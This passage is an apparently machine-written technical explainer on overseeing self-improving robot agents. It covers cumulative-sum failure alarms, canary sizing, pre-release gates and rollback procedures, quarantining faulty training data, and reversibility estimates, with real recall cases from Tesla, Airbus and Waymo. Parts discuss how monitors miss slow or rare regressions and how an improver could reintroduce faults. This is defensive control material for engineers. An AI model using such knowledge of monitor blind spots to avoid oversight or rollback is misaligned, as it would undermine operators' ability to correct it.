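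Rollback is also a poor remedy for drift. In Qin and colleagues' simulated drift tests in *Governed Capability Evolution*, task success only partially recovered after rollback because the older version still had to work with the noisy sensors or delayed motors. When the drift was mild, their monitor often restricted the new version before it failed completely. A restriction such as a lower speed gives engineers time to find the cause.

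### A cumulative-sum alarm

Suppose the packing arm normally fails on 10% of picks and the operators want to know quickly if that doubles. Checking the failure rate once a day is slow, and reacting to every run of failures produces frequent false alarms. The statistician E. S. Page published a better method, the cumulative-sum chart, in 1954. Hospitals now use it to monitor surgery. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) gives the version for yes-or-no outcomes.

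With $\theta_0$ for the normal failure rate and $\theta_1$ for the rate the alarm should detect, each pick changes a running sum $S$:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + W_i), \qquad W_i = \begin{cases}\ln(\theta_1/\theta_0) & \text{after a failure}\\[2pt] \ln\dfrac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0} & \text{after a success}\end{cases}$$

A running sum can be used to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%. Each failure adds $\ln 2 = 0.693$ and each success subtracts 0.118. The sum never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, here 5.

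Six successes in a row cancel one failure. At the normal rate there are nine successes for every failure, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the failure rate doubles, there are only four, and the sum rises on average by

$$0.2 \times 0.693 - 0.8 \times 0.118 = 0.044$$

per pick. At that pace it reaches 5 after roughly 113 picks. The exact average is slightly lower, about 97, because the floor at zero cuts off some of the downward movement.

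#### False alarms

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but ordinary bad luck reaches it more often.

| Threshold | Picks to an alarm after failures double | Picks between false alarms | Time between false alarms, 16 arms | Time between false alarms, one arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 | 640 | 24 minutes | 6 hours |
| 5 | 113 | 5,400 | 3.4 hours | 54 hours |
| 7 | 158 | 41,000 | 26 hours | 17 days |

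A threshold of 5 suits one arm on trial, but with the whole fleet it would cause false alarms that interrupt work several times a shift. Raising it to 7 makes false alarms almost eight times rarer and delays detection by 45 picks, which 16 arms make in under two minutes. The choice also depends on what an alarm triggers, because operators can tolerate more frequent false alarms if each one calls an engineer to look at a chart than if it switches every arm to an older version.

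The floor at zero prevents earlier good performance from masking a later decline. A simpler chart keeps a running tally of actual failures minus expected failures. If the expected failure rate is 10% and the arm has made 1,000 picks with a failure rate of 5%, the tally is 50 failures below expectation. If the rate then jumped to 20%, the tally would take another 500 picks to return to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the two kinds of chart on simulated surgical data and found that the cumulative sum detected changes much better.

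#### Fitting the alarm to the work

Some items are harder to pack than others, just as some patients face more risk in surgery. Cordier and colleagues adjust for this by giving each operation its own expected risk, so a bad outcome counts for more in a low-risk patient. The packing arm could use the same formula. If the alarm is set to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, a failure adds 0.64 to the running score for an item type that normally fails 5% of the time, but 0.43 for one that normally fails 30% of the time. This makes a truckload of awkward items less likely to set off the alarm.

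The alarm's normal failure rate has to come from the same source as the later readings. With the error rates used earlier, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, the success detector reports 12.5% failures when the true rate is 10%. If the operators feed those reports into an alarm set for 10%, false alarms come about every 900 picks instead of every 5,400. Setting the alarm for the detector's own readings, 12.5% normally and 20% after the true rate doubles, prevents these extra false alarms, but raises the straight-line estimate of the time to detect the doubling from 113 picks to about 224.

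The operators also need several sums, one for each version and one for each arm. If a loose finger doubles one arm's failure rate, the fleet's rate rises only from 10% to 10.6%, and the pooled sum will hardly react. That arm's own sum would reach the threshold after about 68 minutes. If a software fault affects every arm, the per-arm sums are slower than the pooled one, because each arm has to collect its own 113 picks. Keeping both kinds of sum covers both cases but causes more false alarms.

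Keeping a separate sum for each item type can expose a lost skill. Suppose failures on flat pouches, which make up a tenth of the work, rise from 10% to 30%. The overall failure rate rises only to 12%, and the pooled alarm takes about 1,200 picks on average to sound. A sum for flat pouches alone would raise an alarm after about 40 pouches, which the fleet handles in 15 minutes.

### Sizing a canary release

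The alarm goes off after the new version has made about 113 picks, regardless of how many arms it runs on. A smaller canary therefore reduces only the number of picks the new version makes after the alarm, while someone confirms it and switches versions. The table assumes that confirming and switching take 10 minutes and that the update has doubled the failure rate from 10% to 20%.

| Arms running the new version | Time to 113 picks | Picks during the 10-minute delay | Total exposed | Extra failures |
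|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 minutes | 17 | 130 | 13 |
| 4 | 17 minutes | 67 | 180 | 18 |
| 16 | 4 minutes | 267 | 380 | 38 |

A small canary helps more when the response to an alarm is slow. If the software switched versions within seconds, all three rows would have about 11 extra failures. If the alarm sounded at night and nobody responded for eight hours, one arm would make 800 more picks, while the full fleet would make 12,800.

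One arm may not be the best choice, because it may have unusual hardware and may handle only a few kinds of item in an hour. Google recommends that a canary be large enough and run long enough to represent the full deployment, including busy periods, since some faults appear only under heavy load. It also recommends testing one new version at a time, so that the effects of different changes can be separated. Running one new version on four arms for a full shift would satisfy both recommendations. If that version doubled the failure rate, the larger test would cause only about five more failures than testing it on one arm for an hour.

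Operators must keep the results for each version separate. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so it adds only one percentage point to the error rate of the whole service. Each measurement should also cover no more time than the canary. An hourly failure count taken during a 30-minute canary includes failures from before the canary began, which could lead operators to reject a good version.

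### A gate and a rollback alarm tested together

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues also compared their simulation gate with an alarm that acts after release. A simulated two-armed robot learned to insert a peg over 13 rounds of training, in four runs with different random seeds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, the researchers damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights, which gave 12 planted regressions. They compared three policies:

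- **No check.** The system installed every new version.
- **Gate.** The system installed a new version only if it passed the gate, which tolerates a reward up to 10% below the incumbent's.
- **Rollback alarm.** The system installed every version, then restored the previous one if the reward in service fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| | No check | Gate | Rollback alarm |
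|---|---|---|---|
| Planted regressions caught | none | 12 of 12, before release | 9 of 12, after release |
| Average drop in reward when planted | 14.5% | none | 17.6% |
| Undamaged versions rejected or reversed | none | 22.5% | none |

The planted faults reduced the reward by 16.0% to 36.4%, so a gate with a 10% margin was almost certain to catch them. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would catch ordinary regressions, which are often smaller. A version that is 5% worse would normally pass. The 22.5% rejection rate is more informative, because the design did not determine it in advance.

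The rollback alarm caught all three planted regressions in three of the runs and none in the fourth, where the drops were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% on the measure the alarm uses. Because all three misses were in the same run, the 12 regressions are closer to four independent observations than to 12. Qin and colleagues then damaged the final version from each run with different amounts of noise. At two-fifths of the original noise or less, the alarm never sounded, even though the average reward in one run fell by 12.7%.

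Rolling back did not visibly speed up recovery. With the rollback alarm, the reward returned to normal after about 0.9 rounds on average. It recovered about as quickly in 11 of the 12 cases with no check, because the next round of training repaired the damage. The learning software in all three arrangements also had its own rule for reverting a skill whose reward fell, which may have helped. A packing fleet that trains once a night would wait a whole day for such a repair.

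The gate kept damaged versions out of service, while the alarm could act only after the robot had performed badly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports two other simulated comparisons that also favour checking before release. Robo-COP, which adopts a retrained policy only after verifying that it is better, reached 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for retraining on a fixed schedule. In the other, an agent revised a robot's harness. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, but testing each one against the current version, with 100 trials per round, raised success from 51% to 67%. But in Yu's experiment, the final version beat every version chosen by a gate, so the value of a gate depends on how often an improver produces bad versions.

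### Losses that an alarm can miss

**Slow losses.** An alarm that compares each round with recent rounds can miss a gradual decline because its baseline falls too. Suppose every update lowers the reward by 5%. Each new value is only about 10% below the median of the previous three, so a 15% alarm never sounds, even though the reward falls by 40% after ten updates. The cumulative sum does better because its normal rate stays fixed, but the problem returns if operators reset that rate after each release.

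Small losses also produce ambiguous alarms. If the packing arm's failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, the alarm with a threshold of 5 sounds about every 1,200 picks instead of every 5,400. Each alarm looks like bad luck when an engineer investigates it, and only the frequency of the alarms indicates a real change. A second sum with a higher threshold, tuned to a rise from 10% to 12%, would handle this case better.

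An alarm can't respond to damage until someone reports it. If customers take five days to complain about crushed goods, a fleet working around the clock will have made 192,000 picks by then and may have switched versions five times. Staff can shorten the delay by opening some cartons every day. If a version crushes 1% of items, opening 100 of its cartons gives a 63% chance of finding at least one crushed item.

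Some rare failures are too dangerous to let continue until their rate becomes clear. In June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), they had occurred in California and Arizona since early April, and Waymo restricted freeway driving before the recall.

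Thirteen incidents across a fleet of that size would barely change an average success rate. For events like these, operators need a different rule that restricts the machine after one confirmed case until someone has explained what happened. The restriction can be narrow, as Waymo's was. If a packing arm throws a glass jar, operators could stop it from handling glass but let it keep packing soft items.

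**Faults shared by the whole fleet.** When every machine runs the same software version, a fault in it is present everywhere, even if only a few machines have met the conditions that expose it. For example, one recall report from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,871 vehicles with the same generation of driving software, all capable of driverless freeway travel. A long record without accidents can therefore be misleading. Sixteen packing arms might make 30,000 picks without an accident, but if all the bags came from one supplier, the arms have been tested on only one kind of bag. When a new kind arrives, every arm may fail in the same shift.

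Machines can also share something outside their own software, such as a network or a central server. On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. According to Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, and police blamed a "system failure". The first reports came in at 8:57 p.m., and nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global (2026).

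Comparing a new policy with a retained incumbent won't reveal a fault in a shared service, because both versions stop together and the difference between them stays at zero. The timing of the stops is a better signal. If each of the 16 packing arms breaks down independently about once in 500 hours, four of them will break down within the same hour only about once in 4,000 years. When an alarm reports simultaneous stops, engineers should check the network, the central server and the item database first, since restoring an older policy would repair none of them.

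## Returning to an earlier version while the system is running

A web team can roll back by sending requests to servers that still run the old version, but Qin and colleagues point out in *Governed Capability Evolution* that this doesn't work for a robot, because two versions can't drive the same motors at once. The packing arm itself has to switch versions, perhaps while holding a jar, and its training program may already be learning from the bad version's picks.

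### The procedure

Suppose the alarm sounds at 2 a.m. and an engineer confirms that the new version drops more items than the old one.

1. **Stop further learning.** The engineer pauses training and blocks new versions from reaching the arms. Otherwise the night's run could install a successor to the faulty version during the rollback.
2. **Bring the machine to a safe state.** Each arm completes or abandons its pick, puts down what it holds and stops clear of the bin.
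3. **Restore a compatible set of components.** The software copies the current memory and logs to a safe place, then loads the old weights with all the files saved alongside them.
4. **Re-estimate the physical state.** The arm measures its camera's position again, checks that its hand is empty and takes new images of the bin. Anything the old version had stored about the scene dates from the last time it ran.
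5. **Test briefly.** The arm packs 20 sturdy items and passes if it succeeds on at least 15. A bad restore that cut success to 50% would fail this test 98% of the time, while a sound version with a 90% success rate would fail about 1% of the time.
6. **Resume at reduced exposure.** One arm works slowly under supervision before the others restart. The old version has a good record, but not in tonight's conditions.
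7. **Keep the evidence.** Staff save the withdrawn version, its sensor recordings and the time of each step.

Operators should check that the old version still loads before they need it. Qin and colleagues check this before each release, and also check that the fallback routines still work and that the monitor still detects known failures. When their prototype rolls back, it removes the new version, reconnects the old one to the planner and logs the change. These are all software steps, and in their simulated tests after drift, rollback restored safe operation only about four times in five.

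Many research systems lack even the software steps. Qin and colleagues note in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that neither ENPIRE nor Yu's AgenticRobotics reports a way to roll back a bad version once it is live.

### Switching in mid-motion

Suppose the arm is carrying a half-kilogram jar to the left at 1 m/s. The new version planned to pass in front of a carton flap. The old version would pass behind it, and its first command after the rollback is to move right at 0.5 m/s. At 30 commands a second, the arm would have 33 ms to change its velocity by 1.5 m/s, which takes an acceleration of 45 m/s², nine times the 5 m/s² assumed earlier for braking. The fingers need about 5.5 newtons of friction to hold the jar during normal braking, but 23 newtons during this jump. If they can supply only 10 newtons, the jar slips out. A motor controller would smooth some of the jump, but the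 arm would then lag behind its commands.

The old policy may also take over in a situation it has never encountered, such as a jar held by its lid. If it relies on earlier camera frames, it will not have them when it starts. Commands that the new version had already queued could still run after the switch unless the software clears them.

Qin and colleagues describe LITHE, a system that loads new control code into a loop running 1,000 times a second without interrupting it. Switching back to an old policy this quickly avoids a gap in the commands, but that policy's first command can still conflict with the motion under way.

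The safest time to switch is usually between trials, which is when Wang and colleagues' robots loaded their new policies. If a robot arm is in the middle of picking up an item, finishing the pick makes sense when little of it remains and the fault lies elsewhere, for example in how the arm chooses its next item. If the fault affects the present motion, such as a grip that crushes jars, the arm should stop at once and let its fallback controller lower the jar. Stopping at once is a poor choice for a machine that isn't safe at rest, such as a robotaxi on a freeway, which has to leave the traffic lane first.

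### A minimum dwell time

Two controllers that each keep a machine stable can still make it unstable if software switches between them quickly. Control engineers prevent this by setting a minimum dwell time, which is how long a controller must run before the next switch.

Let $V$ measure how far the machine is from its intended motion. Suppose a switch can multiply $V$ by at most $\mu$, and that either controller then shrinks it by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over a time $t$. With a dwell time of $\tau$, each cycle multiplies $V$ by at most $\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}$, which is below 1 if

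$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}$$

If a switch can triple the deviation and either controller halves it every second, the dwell time must exceed 1.6 seconds to ensure that the deviation shrinks overall. Switching every second could increase the deviation by 50% each time, or 58-fold after ten switches. Switching every three seconds would reduce it to three-eighths or less each time.

The system can also switch back and forth between versions over minutes or hours. Suppose a supplier sends bags that double the failure rate of both versions. If the software changed versions at every alarm, the 16 arms would switch about every 113 picks, or every four minutes, and spend much of the night restarting. The operators could instead keep the restored version running for at least 1,000 picks, or about 38 minutes. If the alarm sounded again in that time, the software would slow or stop the arms and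 call an engineer.

A dwell time should delay only the return to a less trusted controller or version, never an emergency stop or a takeover by the fallback.

### When the old version is the wrong destination

Qin and colleagues argue that restoring the earlier weights of a learned skill may not restore its performance, because that performance depends on an environment that may have changed since training. Reverting a web service, by comparison, restores a state that is known to work.

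An earlier version may no longer work as well if conditions have changed since it was last used. Suppose last month's version learned from matt bags, Wednesday's version adapted to glossy ones, and Friday's version is faulty. Last month's version has the longest track record, but Wednesday's probably suits the current bags better. The engineer should compare the two earlier versions on today's items before choosing which to restore.

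An earlier version may not work correctly if the hardware has changed since it last ran. For example, if a technician has since fitted gripper fingers that are 8 mm longer, the earlier version may drive them 8 mm too deep into the bin. The engineer has to update that version's calibration or choose a version made for the new fingers.

**A rollback can remove a safety fix.** Suppose Friday's version drops more pouches but is the first that stops when a person reaches into the bin. Rolling back would reduce the drops but also remove that protection. Engineers can avoid this by keeping such protections outside the policy, where a rollback doesn't affect them. Each version's record should also list its known hazards, so that nobody restores a dangerous version in a hurry.

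### Choosing a response

The monitor in *Governed Capability Evolution* can let a version continue, restrict it, refer the problem to a person, or roll it back. A withdrawn version may return to isolated or shadow testing, or be limited to lower-risk settings. The table compares rollback with the main alternatives.

| Response | What favours it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The fault began with one release, and an earlier version suits today's hardware and conditions | The machine loses the release's other improvements |
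| Stop | The harm is severe or unexplained, and the machine is safe at rest | No work gets done |
| Restricted mode | The fault appears only in conditions that operators can recognise and avoid | Operators may misjudge which conditions are safe |
| Forward repair | Engineers know the cause, or every earlier version has the fault too | A repair takes time to test and can add new faults |

Operators often need to stop the system, roll it back, or both before repairing it. Stopping takes seconds and rolling back takes minutes or hours, and either gives engineers time to develop a repair.

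### Withdrawals from cars and aircraft

Developers made all the updates in the following cases, so none involved a machine rewriting its own software from experience. The official records still show how companies choose a response when faulty software is already controlling vehicles.

#### Tesla's driver-assistance beta

Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to a limited group of owners. The next morning, drivers began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the company cancelled pending installations within hours. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, reverted the software to the nearest available version, or did both.

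Chief executive Elon Musk announced a temporary return to version 10.2, according to NDTV (2021). But Tesla North's *Tesla Removes FSD Beta 10.3, Reverts to 2021.36.5.1 Without FSD Beta* (2021) reports that the cars received the ordinary public release, which did not include the beta. Switching off automatic braking stopped the false alarms but also removed real protection.

By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. When a car woke from a standby mode, two chips could lose contact. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and gave wrong estimates of other vehicles' speed. Tesla tested a repair overnight, began installing it on Monday morning and switched the braking back on. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

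A test that always began with the car fully running would have missed this fault, so the packing arm's brief test after a rollback should include a restart and a wake-up from standby.

#### The Airbus A320's flight-control computer

On October 30, 2025, an A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command and briefly lost a little altitude. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency attributes the underlying weakness to a software update in an onboard computer. On November 28, it ordered airlines to change the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons from version L104 to version L103+ before the next flight.

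About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). On newer aircraft, engineers could essentially reverse the update between flights, but older ones needed a hardware fix. AeroMorning reports that Airbus estimated about three hours of work per aircraft. A rollback plan therefore has to identify which machines can load the old version and which need new parts.

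EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) retains the order and shows several steps of a careful rollback. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. They may not reinstall L104 on a corrected aircraft, and they must amend the flight manual to match the aircraft's configuration. The directive also permits approved versions later than L103+, so airlines can still move to a newer version that fixes the problem.

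#### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo fixed a fault that first appeared in its release of August 20, 2025 with a new version instead of returning to an earlier one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles. The release made this feature dangerous without changing it, by changing how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

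The first known case occurred on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a repair between November 5 and 17. In its chronology, Waymo doesn't mention performing or considering a rollback. Returning to the previous release would have removed the fault, but also any improvements made since August. The behaviour caused no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last on November 14, during the installation.

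In two later cases, Waymo began with restrictions. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down but kept driving. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final repair when it submitted the report on May 6.

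Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the events surrounding the freeway construction-zone recall. After six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, it limited freeway driving until it had improved how its service recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo began installing a repair on June 16 and resuming freeway trips on June 25. The first measures had not prevented cars from entering closed areas in a different way, so the condition for lifting a restriction should cover the hazard as well as the incident that revealed it.

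Both 2026 recalls cover software dating back to March 2022. Restoring the previous release would therefore have left the defects in place, while a restriction could work the same day.

#### What carries over to self-improving agents

Operators of any machine must choose how to respond to a fault and match software to hardware, and they benefit from a permanent record. Diagnosis may be much slower for a self-improving agent. Tesla reproduced its fault and wrote a repair within a day, but Qin and colleagues point out that a retrained skill has no list of changes to search. The agent may also have trained on data the faulty version collected before anyone noticed the problem.

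### Quarantining data and memory

Suppose the withdrawn version ran on all 16 packing arms for 12 hours and crushed 960 of the 19,200 items it handled (5%). The success detector can't sense damage inside the packaging, so it labelled the crushed items as successes. If half of the next training batch comes from that run and half from older data, in which 0.1% of items were crushed, crushed items labelled as successes will make up about 2.6% of the batch. A candidate trained on that batch from the restored weights could learn the same hard grip.

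Quarantine means staff keep this data but block the training program from reading it. It should cover all such data from when the faulty version took control, which may be hours or days before the alarm. Each pick needs two version labels, one for the policy that made it and one for the detector that scored it. If the detector was faulty, its scores are suspect whichever policy made the picks.

Much of the data may be recoverable. A repaired detector can relabel recordings that show the outcome clearly, and training on correctly labelled failures can help the next candidate avoid them. Recordings can't show whether the contents of a carton were crushed, however, so picks that may have damaged the contents should stay in quarantine unless staff have opened the cartons.

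The agent's memory also needs to be rolled back. The faulty version might have written a note to grip blue pouches harder, which the restored version would then follow. Restoring the old memory file removes that note, but it also removes correct ones, such as the new location of a shelf. Staff can check the removed notes and add back the correct ones.

The faulty data may also have influenced later policies, a retrained detector or the failure rate that the alarm treats as normal. How far back engineers must go depends on the training method. RECAP retrains from the original pretrained network in each round, so removing the faulty trials from the dataset also removes their influence from the next policy. A loop that continues from the previous round's weights keeps their influence, so engineers have to return to weights saved before the first training run that used the faulty data.

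Some learners also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they repeatedly train on. The simulated robot in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* learned this way. Restoring such a learner's weights leaves the faulty version's attempts in its buffer, so engineers have to restore or filter the buffer too.

### Restoring the improver

Suppose that on Monday the packing agent changed its rule for selecting training picks to favour fast ones, and Tuesday's policy then began throwing fragile items into cartons. If an engineer restores Monday's policy but leaves the new rule in place, Wednesday's candidate policy will probably have the same fault, even if Tuesday's picks are quarantined.

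In the comparisons of improvers that Han and colleagues propose, the update code, the improver's own parameters and its memory of earlier learning all move with the improver. This is also a useful list of what to restore in a rollback. An engineer who doesn't know whether the fault began in the learner or the improver should restore both from the same date. Before learning resumes, the restored improver can train a candidate on a stored dataset as a check. Training involves chance, so the candidate won't match an earlier one exactly, but its test scores should fall within the usual range.

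When rolling back a change, the engineer should restore the old method but add an entry describing what went wrong. Without that record, a proposer that uses earlier results, like Yang and Xu's, could suggest the same change again.

An agent that keeps training can produce a new policy with the same fault but a different fingerprint, so a ban on the withdrawn file, like EASA's ban on L104, is not enough. The operators should add the failure to the gate's tests, in this case by having each candidate pack fragile items at full speed. They should also keep the rollback program and saved versions where the improver can't edit or delete them.

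### What EmbodiedGovBench tests

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether robots stay within their permissions when software changes or something fails. A robot can complete its task and still fail the test, for example by using a capability that an upgrade has prohibited. It covers single robots and fleets, including fleets that run several software versions at once.

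The experiment used 125 scenarios in a household simulator, 25 of them about upgrades. In those 25, during a task, a capability changed version, gained or lost permissions, or became obsolete. The robot had to detect the change, check its plan against the new permissions, and either continue safely or refuse.

Qin and colleagues compared four planners. The one with explicit checks for versions and permissions detected every upgrade and violated no permissions, but it completed only 80% of tasks. The other three completed every task but detected 40% to 68% of upgrades and had violation rates of 28% to 50%. The planner with checks was much worse at adapting its plan after an upgrade than at detecting one. It scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adaptation, and the others scored zero.

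The comparison favours the planner with checks because its checks closely match the faults in the scenarios. Two of the other planners were simplified imitations of published systems, so their scores are weak evidence of how the originals would perform.

Another 25 scenarios tested recovery from failed grasps, blocked paths and timeouts, and about 30% of them included a second fault. All four planners scored perfectly on keeping recovery local and asking for help appropriately, but completed only 44% to 48% of the tasks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios were not hard enough to distinguish good recovery from blind retrying.

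The proposal's list of possible measures includes how often an upgrade has to be rolled back, but the scoring formula leaves this out, and the upgrade scenarios don't require the robot to restore an earlier version. A direct test would trigger a rollback while the robot is holding an object. It would record how long the robot takes to reach a safe state, whether the restored version performs as well as it did before, and whether the next round of training brings the fault back.

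## Repairing physical effects and limiting acts that cannot be undone

After the packing fleet crushed 960 items overnight, a rollback prevents further crushing but leaves 960 customers with broken goods. The operators' options for dealing with a physical effect depend on whether anyone can reverse it.

### Four kinds of effect

| Kind of effect | Packing-arm example | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
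| The machine can reverse it | A pouch lands on the carton's rim | The arm picks it up and tries again |
| A person can repair it at a cost | A stronger grip wears down the finger pads | A technician fits new pads |
| Operators can only compensate for it | The fingers burst a bag of flour | Staff throw the flour away and send another bag |
| It is permanent | The arm crushes a worker's hand | The worker gets treatment and money but never recovers full use of the hand |

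A machine can also change people's habits, which managers can usually repair with some effort. Suppose a new version mispacks so rarely that staff stop checking cartons. Three months later, a fault forces a rollback to an older version that mispacks more often. Managers then also have to bring back the checks, but they may not realise that the checks had stopped.

Delay can make an effect harder to repair. Staff can wipe up spilled juice in a minute, but juice left overnight may seep into a conveyor's bearings.

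A single failure rate does not separate failures the robot can retry from those that cause damage. *Stow* (2025) reports on a robot that packs items into fabric storage pods in a large e-commerce warehouse, where people labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. They counted an attempt as unproductive if the robot failed to insert the item but still held it securely and could try again later. They recorded damage, either to the item or to goods already in the pod, in 244 attempts, or about one in 410. Showing that an update had doubled this damage rate would take about 9,600 attempts with each version, and the updated version would cause damage in about 47 of its attempts.

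### A second policy that learns to undo

ENPIRE's agents wrote programs to reset the scene between trials. A robot can also learn to reset the scene. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together in simulation. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns the scene to its starting condition.

The reset policy comes with a value estimate, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which predicts how well a reset would go if the robot took action $a$ in situation $s$. If a successful reset scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. This estimate can veto the forward policy:

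1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. If $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
3. Otherwise the robot acts, and the forward policy proposes its next action.
4. When the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to restore the start.
5. If it fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the scene.

For example, with a threshold of 80%, a packing arm could slide a jar towards the middle of a shelf if it estimated a 97% chance of returning it, but not towards the edge if it estimated a 55% chance.

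Such estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 networks and, in most experiments, used the lowest of the networks' estimates. With only one network, a simulated arm failed to learn to push a puck and still needed many manual resets.

The full method learned the pushing task somewhat more slowly than ordinary training with a manual reset after every attempt, but it reached the same score with half the manual resets. With a simulated runner on a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and reached a much higher final score, probably because the runner spent less time stranded at the bottom. Letting the reset policy try four times before calling a person cut manual resets in the pushing task by a further factor of 2.5, but reduced the score by up to a quarter.

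Resets can also improve what a robot learns. In one task, a robot had to swing a ball into a cup. Without resets, once the robot had caught the ball, it kept it in the cup and never learned to catch the ball from its usual hanging position.

Eysenbach and colleagues name two limits of their method that matter for machines that can break things. The robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous situation until it has been in that situation or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but did not test this.

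In the pushing task, the score used to train the reset policy also fails to reflect damage. It depends mainly on the puck's distance from its starting point, so a cracked puck in the right place would score as well as an intact one.

### Estimating whether an action is reversible

A learning robot usually has no physics model to predict which actions it could undo, as Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. The method it describes, from *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), instead trains a network to put pairs of recorded events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible action probably separates them.

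On the packing arm, recordings would show broken jars only after intact ones, so the network would give that order a score of nearly 100%. A pouch would move from left to right about as often as from right to left, so the score for either order would be about 50%. An agent can then avoid actions whose order score is close to 100%.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, point out that such a score reflects the habits of the agent that produced the data. An arm that never takes items out of cartons would learn that packing is irreversible, even though cartons can be unpacked. The method also looks only at events within a fixed time window, so it can miss slow reversals, and it applies one threshold to every action.

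Their own estimate counts returns. After each action, the program waits up to $K$ steps and sets $y = 1$ if the agent gets back to where it was, or $y = 0$ if it doesn't. It then updates the estimate $\Phi$ for that action in that situation:

$$\Phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Phi + \alpha\, y$$

The agent loses reward in proportion to $1 - \Phi$. In two simple grid games, the full method reduced falls from a cliff by more than 99.8% and a taxi's illegal moves by at least 99.9%. But Sorstkins and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from another part of the method, which returns the agent to its previous square after a bad move. This takes one line of code in a simulator, but software cannot undo physical damage such as a shattered jar.

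#### Why rare harm escapes the estimate

Suppose a fast swing of the packing arm breaks something once in 10,000 picks. A log of 1,000 picks has a 90% chance of containing no breakage, and the swing would look safe in an estimate learned from such a log.

Logging a breakage may do little to prevent another. If $\Phi$ is close to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, one breakage lowers $\Phi$ to about 0.99, and 500 harmless swings bring it back above 0.9999. A rule that blocks actions below 0.95 would never block the swing. The estimate also measures only how often the arm fails to return, so a broken jar counts the same as a pouch that rolled out of reach.

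Engineers therefore have to supply other information about rare harm, such as an item's price, the breaking strength of its material or the force that injures a hand.

### Asking a person for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) wanted to free people from having to watch a robot in case it gets stuck. They call a state irreversible if the robot can't recover from it alone, for example after knocking an object off the table. A person can still repair most of these states, in this case by putting the object back.

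The PAINT method trains a classifier to predict whether the robot can still recover, and the robot calls a person when the predicted probability falls below 50%. The person resets the scene and labels the recording made since the last visit. Once the robot gets stuck, it stays stuck for the rest of the recording, so the person only has to find when that happened. They do this by binary search, checking whether the robot was stuck at the middle step, discarding half the recording, and repeating with the half that remains. A recording of 1,000 steps takes about ten checks.

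The labels also train the robot to avoid getting stuck, since every action that leads to an irreversible state receives a heavy penalty. In practice, prevention relies on this penalty, because the robot calls for help when the classifier classifies it as already stuck. Operators who want an earlier call could raise the cut-off from 50% to 80%, but this would lead to more unnecessary visits.

In simulation, PAINT needed 80 manual resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or about one for every 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace, which calls a person only after a reset has failed, needed significantly more. PAINT also needed people to answer about 1,000 questions for the mug and 2,100 for the peg.

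Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier may rate a kind of trap as safe if the robot first meets it late in training. The robot would then stay stuck without calling for help. A time limit on each task would catch many of these cases.

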